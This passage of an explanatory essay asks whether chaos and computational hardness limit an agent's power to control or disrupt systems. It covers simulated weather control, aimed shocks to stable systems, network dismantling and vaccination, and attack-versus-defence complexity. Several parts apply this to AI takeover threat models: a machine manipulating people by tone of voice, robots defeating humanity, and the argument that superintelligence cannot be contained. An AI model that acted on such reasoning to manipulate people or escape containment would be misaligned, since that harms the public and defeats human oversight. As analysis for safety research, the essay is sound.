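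To do this, the controller must move after the opponent, see where the ball is, and know the rule exactly. It must also begin near one of the four positions, and its strategy fails if the opponent can shove the ball by more than 4.

### Experiments with simulated weather

Meteorologists have begun testing these ideas in simulations. Takemasa Miyoshi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argues that forecasting and controlling the weather are twin problems. Forecasters use observations to keep a model in step with the real atmosphere. RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes the idea that a controller would use small interventions to keep the atmosphere in step with a chosen run of the model, perhaps one in which a typhoon does no damage. The mathematics is similar, but control is much harder in practice because it means changing the real atmosphere, whereas a forecaster can easily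 change any number in a model.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested control on a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The system's state loops around two "wings", like a butterfly's, and switches between them at irregular times. They aimed to keep the state in one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops.

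One simulation stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of its state, once every eight steps. After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the present state. If any of them showed a switch, the controller pushed the simulated nature at each of the next seven steps. It determined the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that switched with one that didn't.

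With forecasts four loops long and pushes of size 0.05, the controller succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The state moved about 0.58 per step, and the controller's estimate of it was typically wrong by 0.32, about six times the size of a push. Pushes of 0.02 were too weak and succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, while pushes of 0.5 succeeded in 21. Many of the controller's pushes were unnecessary, which did no harm when they were small but made success less likely when they were large. Pushes in random directions were ineffective, which shows that the small pushes worked only because the controller had information about where to aim them.

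Forecasts shorter than two and a half loops rarely worked. A weak push needs time to grow, so the controller needed a longer forecast than the pinball player, who could push harder and never looked more than two bounces ahead. Salles and colleagues repeated the experiment with more combinations, using a neural network to estimate the state. The table gives their number of successes in 40 runs.

| Forecast length | Push 0.03 | Push 0.05 | Push 0.1 | Push 0.5 |
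|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 loops | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| 2 loops | 0 | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2.5 loops | 0 | 31 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 loops | 0 | 38 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 loops | 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A controller that can forecast only two loops ahead instead of four needs pushes about three times as strong to do as well. Calculating the pushes better can also make them smaller. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a method that searches for the smallest push likely to achieve the goal. With forecasts of the same length, it needed smaller pushes than Miyoshi and Sun's method, and it also worked with shorter forecasts.

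The exact thresholds are less certain than the pattern. Salles and colleagues' preprint has not been peer reviewed. When they used a standard estimation method similar to Miyoshi and Sun's, pushes of 0.03 succeeded in only 4 of 40 runs, compared with 39 in the original study.

#### Fewer extremes in a larger model

*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) moves to a model with 40 variables, which represent some weather quantity at 40 sites around a circle of latitude. It defines an extreme event as a value so high that it occurs in only two six-hour periods a year. Most states of the model meet the goal of avoiding such events, but without control about 200 of them would occur each century. Again, random pushes did not reduce the number.

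Steering this model takes little information. Errors grow in 13 independent directions, and the fastest-growing error doubles every 2.1 days. Under the data-rate theorem, the required rate is the sum of the bits needed for each direction, which is at most about six bits a day. The simulated weather stations supplied far more than that, with 40 noisy readings every six hours.

Force is more of a problem, because nobody can push the weather everywhere at once. When the controller could act at only one site, the method of Sun and colleagues prevented about 60 percent of extreme events in one setting. Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*. When a seven-day forecast showed an extreme event coming, their controller simulated a push at each of the 40 sites, with ten forecasts per site, and chose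 the site whose worst forecast was least bad. It reconsidered the choice every 24 hours. Over a simulated thousand years, this prevented 94 percent of extreme events, and acting at two sites prevented 99.4 percent. The pushes were substantial, though, each cancelling a fifth of the constant force that drives the model at the chosen site.

#### A simulated cyclone

People have tried to weaken real storms. In 1961, an aircraft released silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and the United States government continued such experiments for about two decades in Project Stormfury. The early results were promising but did not hold up. Interest has since returned, and *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) mentions a Japanese programme that is looking for ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050.

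Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) applied feedback to a cyclone in a realistic weather model in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, with support from that programme. The simulation covered an area 2,000 km square, with grid points 5 km apart. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller estimated the storm's state from simulated observations, ran 100 one-hour forecasts, and removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air where this seemed most likely to weaken the storm. It aimed to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since a higher pressure means a weaker storm.

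The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one that restricted the controller to the fewest places. Effective interventions could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, while an earlier study of cooling the ocean concluded that about 100,000 would be necessary. But within those areas, the controller had to remove as much vapour as a 25 to 50 percent cut in evaporation from the sea would. It also had to keep moving to new places, which would be hard for real ships or aircraft. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that the method is feasible, and they tested it on a single simulated storm.

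In all these experiments, the controller's forecasts used the same equations as the simulated nature, so the controller never had to cope with a wrong model, as real forecasters do. The goals were also fairly broad at any one moment. One wing of the butterfly contains about half of the possible states, and a somewhat weaker cyclone can take many forms. The experiments support the claim that feedback can keep a system within a broad range of states for a long time with limited force. They provide much less evidence that anyone could produce a particular weather pattern on a chosen day.

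### Where feedback fails

Feedback depends on measuring the right variables. Miyoshi and Sun found that their controller could work with several subsets of the three variables, but not with the third alone. That variable behaves identically in both wings, so even a perfect measurement of it cannot show which wing the system is in.

The measurements must also come often enough. When Salles and colleagues measured every 25 steps instead of every 8, pushes of 0.5 went from succeeding in all 40 runs to failing in all 40, even with the longest forecasts. Pushes of 0.1 still succeeded in 38. The stronger pushes probably failed because the controller kept applying them long after the measurements were out of date. Miyoshi and Sun had found no such harm from measuring less often, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

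A delay between measuring and acting does similar damage. If the pinball player's correction relies on a position measured three bounces earlier, the camera's 0.1 mm error has already grown to 12.5 mm, more than the player can tolerate. Pushing harder won't help, because the player no longer knows which way to push. With feedback, the agent doesn't need to forecast all the way to the goal, but it must still forecast across its own delay. This was easy in the 40-site model, where Mitsui and colleagues made their controller wait six hours before acting, because the fastest-growing errors increase by only about 9 percent in that time.

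A controller with limited force also cannot recover once a deviation grows too large. Suppose deviations grow fivefold at each bounce and the player can then move the ball by at most 4 mm. A deviation of 0.9 mm grows to 4.5 mm, and the push reduces it to 0.5 mm. A deviation of 1.1 mm grows to 5.5 mm and is still 1.5 mm after the push, so it keeps growing with each bounce. In general, if each bounce multiplies deviations by a, a controller with a maximum push of U can recover only from deviations smaller than U/(|a| − 1), even if it knows the ball's position perfectly.

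Mistakes are more serious when they can't be reversed. An agent using Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method can wait for another chance if it loses control of the logistic map, but a pinball player can't once the last ball drops between the flippers. When a single failure is final, even a very reliable controller will probably fail in the end, like the guard who watched the logistic map. Engineers can add buffers and redundancy so that one failure is not final, but feedback alone does not provide them.

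Finally, the agent has to stay connected to the system. If it has been holding x at 0.75 to within 10⁻⁶ and then loses its connection, x moves out of reach after about 12 steps. After about 20, the system behaves as if the agent had never been there. An opponent can therefore defeat precise control by cutting the link, without knowing the system's state. How much harm this does depends on the system. The weather would only return to its ordinary behavior, but the ball on the track would soon be lost.

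In the story that AI Impacts ridiculed, about the altered tone of voice, the machine acts once and then has no further contact with the people involved. It must therefore foresee everything that follows, including what other people do to put things right. The argument from chaos is strong against such a plan but much weaker against a machine that keeps talking to the people involved, because that machine would need to predict each person only until their next conversation.

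## How hard a push it takes to upset a stable system

Stability makes disruption harder than the claim about unpredictability suggests, just as feedback makes precise control easier. If almost any disturbance could ruin a system, chance would have ruined most systems long ago. Storms, mistakes and breakdowns constantly disturb forests, companies and cities at random, yet most of these systems are still working a year later. A random push by an agent is just another accident of this sort, and these systems have already survived many.

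A system's long survival is evidence that it is not very fragile. If random shocks destroy systems of some kind at a steady rate of r per year, the probability that one of them lasts T years is exp(−rT). At 3 percent a year, only one in twenty would last a century, so a system that has lasted that long probably faces a lower rate. The evidence is weaker if someone chose the system for its age, since systems that collapsed early could not have been chosen.

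A long-lived system rarely reaches a ruined state by itself, so ruining it is a narrow goal for an agent without a forecast, however many ruined states there are. But the system's record of survival covers only shocks of the strengths and directions that have occurred by chance, so it is much weaker evidence about how the system would respond to a push that someone has aimed.

### Leaving the basin of attraction

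A system that recovers from ordinary shocks lies in a basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns to the same stable condition. To disrupt it, an agent has to push it out of the basin. A system with one variable shows what this takes:

dx/dt = x − x³.

The right side is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x rises towards 1, and above 1 it is negative, so x falls back to 1. Every positive number therefore belongs to the basin of 1, and every negative number to the basin of −1, with the boundary at 0. Here 1 represents the working condition and −1 the broken one.

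A downward kick of 0.9 takes x from 1 to 0.1, and x returns to 0.99 in about four units of time. A downward kick of 1.1 takes x from 1 to −0.1, and x then slides to −1 and stays there. After an upward kick of any size, x returns to 1.

Smaller kicks can add up if they come quickly. Two kicks of 0.6 back to back take x from 1 to −0.2. If two units of time pass between them, x recovers to 0.96 before the second kick, which takes it only to 0.36, and it then recovers again. A steady downward push can also upset the system, either by reducing the kick needed or, if it is strong enough, by itself. A push of 0.2 moves the resting point from 1 to 0.88 and the ridge from 0 to 0.21, so a kick of 0.67 is then enough to break the system. A steady push above 0.385 removes the working resting point entirely, so the system cannot return to it.

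### Aimed and unaimed pushes

Most systems have many variables, and a push can move all of them at once. Suppose the first of a system's n variables follows the rule above, and the others return to their resting values from any distance. The system then has one weak direction, because it breaks only if a push lowers the first variable by more than 1.

An agent that knows the weak direction needs a push just larger than 1. An agent that doesn't know it pushes in a random direction, and most of the push goes into variables that recover. If the push has size F, the squares of its n components add up to F². No direction is favoured, so each square averages F²/n, and the typical component along the weak direction is F/√n. With n = 100, that is a tenth of the push, so an unaimed push must be about ten times as strong as an aimed one for its typical component in that direction to reach 1. Even then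 it breaks the system only 16 percent of the time, because it often points the wrong way or falls short.

When a push is partly aimed, knowledge and force substitute for each other, as they do in control. The table shows this trade-off for n = 100, and its last column gives the same chance in bits.

| Size of push | Largest angle from the weak direction | Chance that a random push works | Bits of aim needed |
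|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25° | 1 in 10³⁹ | 130 |
| 2 | 60° | 1 in 19 million | 24 |
| 3 | 71° | 1 in 3,000 | 12 |
| 5 | 78° | 1 in 44 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 84° | 1 in 6 | 2.6 |

A system can survive many random pushes and still be vulnerable to a smaller, well-aimed one. With these numbers, a system would have a 95 percent chance of surviving a million random pushes of size 2, recovering after each, but a single push of size 1.1 in the right direction would then break it.

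Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, derived a similar result for any system whose basin has a smooth edge. If σ is the smallest push that can tip the system and q is slightly larger, the chance that a random push of size q succeeds is proportional to

(q − σ)^((n − 1)/2).

With 100 variables, halving the margin by which a random push exceeds the threshold divides its chance of disrupting the system by about 8 × 10¹⁴. They conclude that a random push just above the threshold is very unlikely to disrupt a system with many variables, although a well-designed push of the same size can.

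The advantage of aiming shrinks when a system has many weak directions. If all 100 variables followed the two-valley rule, and the system failed when any one of them crossed its ridge, a random push of size 4 would succeed about 44 percent of the time. Knowing where to push would then reduce the force needed by a factor of about four instead of ten. This case best fits the picture of a fragile system that almost anything can upset, but such a system would also be the least likely to survive long enough for anyone to attack it.

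### The average shock and the worst one

Researchers seldom know a real system's weak directions, so they have developed ways to measure how hard the system is to upset. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed basin stability, the probability that a system returns to its working condition after a random, possibly large shock. They contrast it with the usual method of measuring how quickly very small disturbances fade.

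One of their examples is a simplified model of a rainforest. Let C be the share of the land that trees cover. Trees die at a rate x and spread at a rate r, but they can spread only if C is above a critical level, because the forest produces much of its own rain:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC above the critical level, and −xC below it.

With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8. If the critical level is 0.3, the forest can recover from any loss up to 0.5. If a drier climate raises the critical level to 0.7, a loss of just over 0.1 turns the forest into savanna. If a shock is equally likely to leave C anywhere between 0 and 1, the drier climate reduces basin stability from 70 to 30 percent. Small losses heal at the same speed in both climates, so someone watching the forest recover from small fires would not notice the change.

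Resistance to small shocks can improve while resistance to large ones gets worse. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators that were meant to move in step. As they rewired the links more randomly, the standard measure of stability against small disturbances improved, but the chance of recovering from a large shock fell exponentially.

Basin stability is easy to estimate with a good model. The researcher simulates many random shocks and counts how often the system recovers. After 500 trials, the standard error is below 0.023, and Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, point out that this holds for any number of variables. They also tested the method on a driven pendulum, which can settle into several motions. The basins of the main ones meet along a fractal boundary, where the outcome is hard to predict because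 a tiny change in the starting state can change which motion results. When they reduced the precision of their calculations, some starting states led to different motions, but the share leading to each motion hardly changed.

An agent can disrupt the pendulum's motion without predicting which motion will follow. Near a fractal boundary, the share of starting states whose outcome is uncertain falls only as a power α of the measurement error. If α were 0.1, halving that share would take measurements about a thousand times more accurate. This badly hampers an agent that wants one particular motion, but an agent that only wants to end the present motion can push the pendulum into a region where most states lead to other motions. Estimates of the share of states that lead to each outcome can be unreliable, however. In a second system, with basins so finely mixed that every neighbourhood of one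 contains pieces of the others, the estimates varied by up to 50 percent with the precision of the calculation.

Basin stability describes the effect of an average shock, but an attacker who can aim is interested in the worst one. The direction in which pushes are most likely to tip a system can differ from the direction in which the smallest push will do it. In Klinshov and colleagues' model of a pendulum under a constant force, backward pushes were less likely than forward ones to tip the system, however strong the constant force was. But once that force was strong enough, the smallest push that could tip the system was a backward one.

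Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, search for this smallest push directly. Their method tries random shocks of decreasing size until it finds a fairly small one that the system does not survive. It then turns the shock towards the direction in which it grows most over a short time, makes it slightly smaller, and repeats both steps until it finds no smaller fatal shock. Different starting shocks can lead to different results, so they run the search many times and keep the smallest fatal shock, though they have no proof that it is the smallest possible.

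They applied the method to models of 59 real communities of plants and pollinating animals. The weakest point was usually a group of specialised species with few ties to the rest. In one community, ten species formed a branch connected to the main network by a single link. The smallest fatal shock reduced the populations of species in and next to the branch and slightly increased those of many competitors elsewhere. All ten species then died out. Few people would guess that increasing some populations helps to kill off others, and a random shock would almost never combine the changes in this way.

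An attacker needs to know a lot about the system to find such a shock, but chaos doesn't destroy that kind of knowledge. Halekotte and Feudel used a list of which species depend on which, and equations for how they grow. They didn't need a long-range forecast, because the system was at rest before the shock. A weak direction also stays the same until the system itself changes. Chaos therefore does little to protect a stable system from an aimed push. Keeping the system's structure secret, or changing it often, might protect it more.

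### How much aim is worth in a network

Many systems are networks of nodes joined by links. Studies of abstract networks measure how many nodes an attacker must remove to break a network up. A network counts as broken when it loses its giant component, the connected piece that contains a large share of all nodes.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was even, with about four links at nearly every node. The other was scale-free, with very few links at most nodes and many at a few hubs. Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average number of steps between two nodes, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. When they removed nodes starting with the best-connected, the scale-free network broke up after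 losing about 18 percent of its nodes and the even one after losing about 28 percent.

Albert and colleagues report that the even network also breaks up at about 28 percent under random removal, but this is hard to reconcile with percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks hold together. A giant component survives as long as a node reached by following a link leads, on average, to more than one further node. In a large random network with four links per node, that average starts at 4 and falls in proportion to the share of nodes remaining, so it reaches 1 only when 75 percent of them are gone. Targeting nodes therefore probably helps a good deal even against a network without hubs.

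Attackers rarely know a network's full structure. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues (2005) studied how much partial knowledge helps them. They used scale-free networks of a million nodes, in which the number of nodes with k links falls as k^(−2.5). The chance that a node would be removed next was proportional to k^α, where α represents the attacker's knowledge. With α = 0, every node is equally likely to be removed, and the attacker has to remove practically all of them to break up the network. With α = 1, a node with ten links is ten times as likely to be removed next as a node with one. About one removal in five then hits the best-connected 1 percent of nodes, and removing 25 percent of all nodes is enough. An attacker who knows every hub needs to remove only about 7 percent.

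Most of the benefit thus comes from the first, crude information. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (2020) supports this with a different rule, in which the attacker looks at a few nodes at a time and removes the best connected one. As the attacker looks at more nodes at a time, the result quickly approaches that of complete knowledge.

Simple rules also come close to the best possible attack. In *Network dismantling*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) estimated that an ideal attacker would need to remove 17.5 percent of the nodes in a random network with 3.5 links per node to leave only small pieces. Their algorithm needed 17.8 percent. A simpler rule, which repeatedly removes the node that scores highest for connections to other well-connected nodes, needed 20.2 percent. By the condition above, random removal would take about 71 percent, so the simple rule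 achieves about 95 percent of the reduction that perfect planning could. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, but an attacker has little reason to try, because many other sets are almost as good.

A defender may get little warning before a network collapses. According to *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026), very different kinds of networks collapse in the same abrupt way under nearly optimal removal, and the giant component and its core of closed loops disappear together.

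These studies probably overstate how easily an informed attacker could break a real system, because they treat every node as equally hard to remove, though a hub may be better protected. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018) lets the effort vary between nodes, which can make a large difference. In the networks that Gallos and colleagues studied, the best-connected 7 percent of nodes hold about 40 percent of all link ends. If the effort of removing a node were proportional to its links, an attacker who knew every hub would need about 40 percent of the effort of removing the whole network to remove those nodes, instead of 7 percent. Gallos and Argyrakis (2007), in *Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks*, also found a large class of scale-free networks that hold together when their best-connected nodes are removed.

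The models leave out repair, which would help the defender, and overload, which would help the attacker. In an overload, the traffic of a lost node falls on its neighbours and breaks them too. Whether a network is connected is also only a rough measure of whether it works, because the paths between nodes can grow so long that the network becomes nearly useless before it breaks up.

### Breaking a network to protect people

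The same mathematics describes vaccination. An infection spreads through contact between people, so it can reach a large share of the population if the network of contacts has a giant component. Vaccinating a person has the same effect as removing a node, because that person no longer passes the infection on. Braunstein and colleagues treat sabotage and vaccination as one problem, and the percentages for one also apply to the other.

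Random vaccination works badly when some people have far more contacts than others. *Invited review* (2013), a survey of research on epidemics in social networks, reports a comparison in which random vaccination produced no observable fall in infection, while vaccinating the best-connected people stopped the spread at very low coverage. But health workers seldom know who those people are. *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a 2014 review, notes more generally that targeting is hard to carry out because it relies on information about people's contacts, and nobody has a complete map of them.

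*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* describes a way to find the hubs without a map of the network. Health workers pick people at random, ask each of them to name a random acquaintance, and vaccinate the acquaintance. Someone with a hundred contacts is a hundred times as likely to be named as someone with one. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) puts the coverage this method needs at about 20 to 25 percent. Gallos and colleagues found a similar figure, 25 percent, for α = 1, as expected, because both methods select people in proportion to their links. The 2007 paper adds a rule that also uses only local information but does nearly as well as full targeting.

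A push out of one basin can also restore a system. Halekotte and Feudel suggest using their method to find the smallest intervention that would return a damaged ecosystem to a healthy state, for example by resettling a few species. This is harder than disruption in one respect, since the push must end in the healthy basin and not merely outside the damaged one. But the intervention doesn't have to hit the healthy state exactly or hold the system there, because the system will move to that state by itself from anywhere in its basin.

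In vaccination, the protectors have the wide goal, because they want to break up the network of contacts and could do so by vaccinating any of a great many sets of people. Nobody can forecast who will infect whom in an outbreak, but vaccinators don't need to, for the same reason that a saboteur doesn't need to know which fragments a broken network will leave.

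## Finding one flaw against showing that there is none

A saboteur or a vaccinator with a complete map of a network still has to work out which nodes to remove. The obstacle here is computational intractability rather than chaos. People often say that intractability also favours disruption, because an attacker only has to find one flaw, while a defender has to show that there is none.

### One input or every input

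Suppose a circuit has 20 input wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1, and one output wire. The machine it controls breaks if the output is ever 1. An attacker needs one input that produces a 1, and a defender needs to know that no input does. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and a computer that tests a million per second can check them all in about a second. With 60 input wires there are 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and the same computer would need about 36,500 years.

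An attacker who has found a breaking input can prove it by running the circuit once. The question "does any input break this circuit?" is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The defender's question, "is this circuit safe for every input?", is in coNP, the class in which every "no" has such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, some safe circuits have no proof of safety that a computer can check quickly.

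The search can take as long for the attacker as for the defender. If exactly one input breaks the 60-wire circuit, an attacker who tries inputs one by one needs about 18,000 years on average to find it. The attacker's task is easy when many inputs break the circuit. If one in a million does, random guessing finds one in about a second. But a defender who has tested a billion random inputs without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than three in a billion are bad, which could still leave 3.5 billion bad inputs.

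The defender may not have to test inputs one by one. Suppose the circuit adds two 30-digit binary numbers in both orders and outputs 1 if the sums differ. It also has 60 input wires, but a short column-by-column proof shows that the sums always agree. Nobody knows a method for arbitrary circuits that is always much faster than trying every input, but a designer can often avoid building one.

### The best attack and the best defence

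Unlike the circuit, many systems respond to an attacker. When someone blocks a road, for example, drivers take another. The goal in an interdiction problem is to find the best attack on a system whose users will then respond as well as they can. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, give an example with two players. In a network, Bob wants to find a clique of a certain size, which is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another. Before he looks, Alice may delete a limited number of nodes. She can win if it is possible, within that limit, to remove at least one node from every clique of that size.

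Problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for every response, ..." belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even if Alice has found the right deletions, she may have no quick way to show that they work, because she would have to rule out every clique Bob might find. Attacks are easier to assess when the users' best response is easy to compute. For example, a navigation program quickly finds the shortest route around any set of blocked roads, so an attacker can quickly check how much delay a given set would cause. Finding the best set is still usually NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, but finding the single road whose loss causes the most delay is easy.

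A fortification problem adds an earlier move, in which the defender makes some parts of the system immune to attack. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, proved how hard several of these problems are. The table combines their results with those of Grüne and colleagues. Each class is the hardest in its row so far, and a "complete" problem is again as hard as any in its class.

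| What the users want | Their best response | Best attack | Best defence against the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortest route | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The greatest flow through a network | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The most valuable load within a weight limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| A large clique | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

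Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues also placed a standard model of defending an electricity grid in Σ₂ᵖ. A problem in which a defender vaccinates some nodes before a virus strikes and quarantines others afterwards is in Σ₃ᵖ. Grüne and colleagues proved a general rule that covers 26 classic problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each further round of protection or attack raises the problem by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

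The best defence is one level above the best attack in every row. Suppose, for example, that a network has 100 links, and the defender can protect five before the attacker cuts five of the others. An attacker who knows which links are protected has 58 million possible attacks to compare, which takes about a minute at a million per second. The defender has 75 million ways to choose the protected links and must test each against 58 million attacks, which takes about 140 years at the same speed.

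But the defender's extra work comes from moving first, and anyone who moved first would face it. If saboteurs had to plant their devices before the defender chose which links to guard, they would have to consider every possible arrangement of guards, while the defender would only have to respond to one arrangement of devices. These results therefore support the claim when the defence must be fixed in advance and the attacker has time to study it, but much less when the defender can wait to see the attack.

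### Acting without seeing the whole state

Planning gets harder when an agent sees only part of the system. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) examines how hard it is to decide whether an agent can reach a given state, or avoid one forever, when the system moves partly by chance and shows only some of its state.

| Goal | With some chance | With certainty |
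|---|---|---|
| Reach a state | Very easy | Exponential time |
| Avoid a state forever | Exponential time | Exponential time |

An agent has some chance of reaching a state if any sequence of possible moves leads there. It can choose every action at random, without remembering or observing anything, and will follow that sequence with a probability above zero. An agent that must avoid a state with certainty has to track the set of states it might be in. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, and in the worst case every method takes exponential time. This limit is proven, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete problems is only widely believed.

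An attacker who needs only some chance of causing a disaster has a far easier problem than a defender who must be certain of preventing one. An attacker who must be certain of success loses this advantage, because reaching a state with certainty is as hard as avoiding one with certainty. The attacker's chance can also be too small to be useful. If the only path to the disaster passes through a hundred rooms, each with one right door and one wrong door, random choices succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In general, no program can estimate the best achievable chance of reaching or avoiding a state. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that such estimates are possible, in exponential time, for a class of systems whose state is revealed from time to time.

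The maintain goal remains hard even when the agent needs only some chance of avoiding a state, rather than certainty. But an agent that accepts a tiny risk at each step, instead of trying to stay safe forever, can sometimes avoid nearly all of the difficulty. One of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples amounts to the following game. A machine places an agent on one of ten circular tracks, whose numbers of positions are the primes from 2 to 29, and the agent cannot see which track it is on. At each step it must press one of ten buttons, each of which is fatal at the last position of one track. Half the time, the agent then returns to the start, and the machine picks a track again. By counting its steps, the agent can always press the button of a track whose last position it cannot be at, until it reaches a step at which it would be at the last position of any track. An eleventh button is safe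 only at that step.

That step is number 6,469,693,230. To be certain of surviving forever, the agent must be able to count that far, although the tracks have only 129 positions in total. Yet an agent that counts to 100 and then guesses runs a risk of less than one in 10³⁰ each time it leaves the start, because it will almost certainly return before it loses count.

### Containing an arbitrary program

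Some questions have no general method of solution, however much time and memory a computer has. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that one of these questions is whether a program will harm people. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker exists that examines any program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running them would harm people.
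2. Take any harmless program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes. By applying the checker to it, anyone could find out whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist.

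The proof rules out a checker that correctly judges every possible program, but it doesn't rule out showing that one particular program is safe. A checker that blocks every program it cannot show to be safe never lets a harmful one through, though it also blocks some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they require containment to allow everything harmless. The proof also doesn't favour attackers. If the new program cured a disease instead of doing harm, the same steps would show that no checker can recognise every beneficial program. An attacker likewise has no general method for determining whether its own programs will ever do their intended damage.

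Alfonseca and colleagues reply that approving only restricted programs would be no use against a superintelligence, because it would need a general-purpose language and the state of the world as input to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove an entire AI system harmless. But a defender can also restrict the programs through which the system acts. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for small programs that run in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Each program must come with a proof of its safety, so whoever supplies the program has to find the proof and the computer's owner only has to check it.

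### When the worst case matters

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that no AI could become much more powerful than people. Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of important problems grows so steeply that even a much better machine would solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument. The proofs of difficulty mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical problems rarely require exact answers or involve the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, but programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 places, and a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as one machine being a thousand times faster than another. And an agent can often change a problem it can't solve, as warehouse owners do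 when they paint lines on the floor for robots to follow.

Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly. They would only need better rules of thumb than people have. A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent replied that some problems, perhaps including predicting chaotic systems, are hard in practice and may always be too hard for AI, but that this doesn't make AI safe.

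Attackers and defenders can both use these shortcuts, but an approximate answer is more useful for some goals than others. In network dismantling, a simple rule came close to the best possible attack, and a defender who protects a nearly optimal set of links will usually do nearly as well as possible too. An approximate answer is less useful to a defender who needs a system free of flaws, because an opponent may find a flaw that remains. For example, Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about 20 million comparisons for a typical list of a million items, but a simple version takes about 500 billion for the worst arrangement. That arrangement almost never occurs by chance, but an attacker can send it on purpose to overload a server. The defender can prevent this by having the program make some of its choices at random, so that no particular list is bad every time.

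AI systems have become good at finding single flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, which are errors that make a program violate a rule it should follow. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code, and 20 when it was given the rule for each program. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being given the rules. Some models may have memorized bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recalled. The tests also uncovered 316 other bugs, and nobody knows how many remain.

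Suppose a program has 100 flaws, its owner finds and fixes 90, and an attacker has an 11 in 21 chance of finding each of the remaining 10. If these chances are independent, the attacker has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding none. The owner would have to fix 99 flaws to reduce the attacker's chance of success to about half. This rough calculation is too pessimistic about the owner's chances if both sides use similar tools, because the attacker's tool would probably miss the same flaws as the owner's.

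### Choosing a system simple enough to verify

A defender can escape this race by building a system and proving that it has no flaws of a certain kind. In this method, called formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what the program must do and prove that the code meets it for every input. A small, simple program then checks each step of the proof.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, found with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No person could read it all, but the organisation that develops Lean had run it through the checker by the next day.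 Similarly, a proof about software gives a defender evidence that covers every input and that other people can check.

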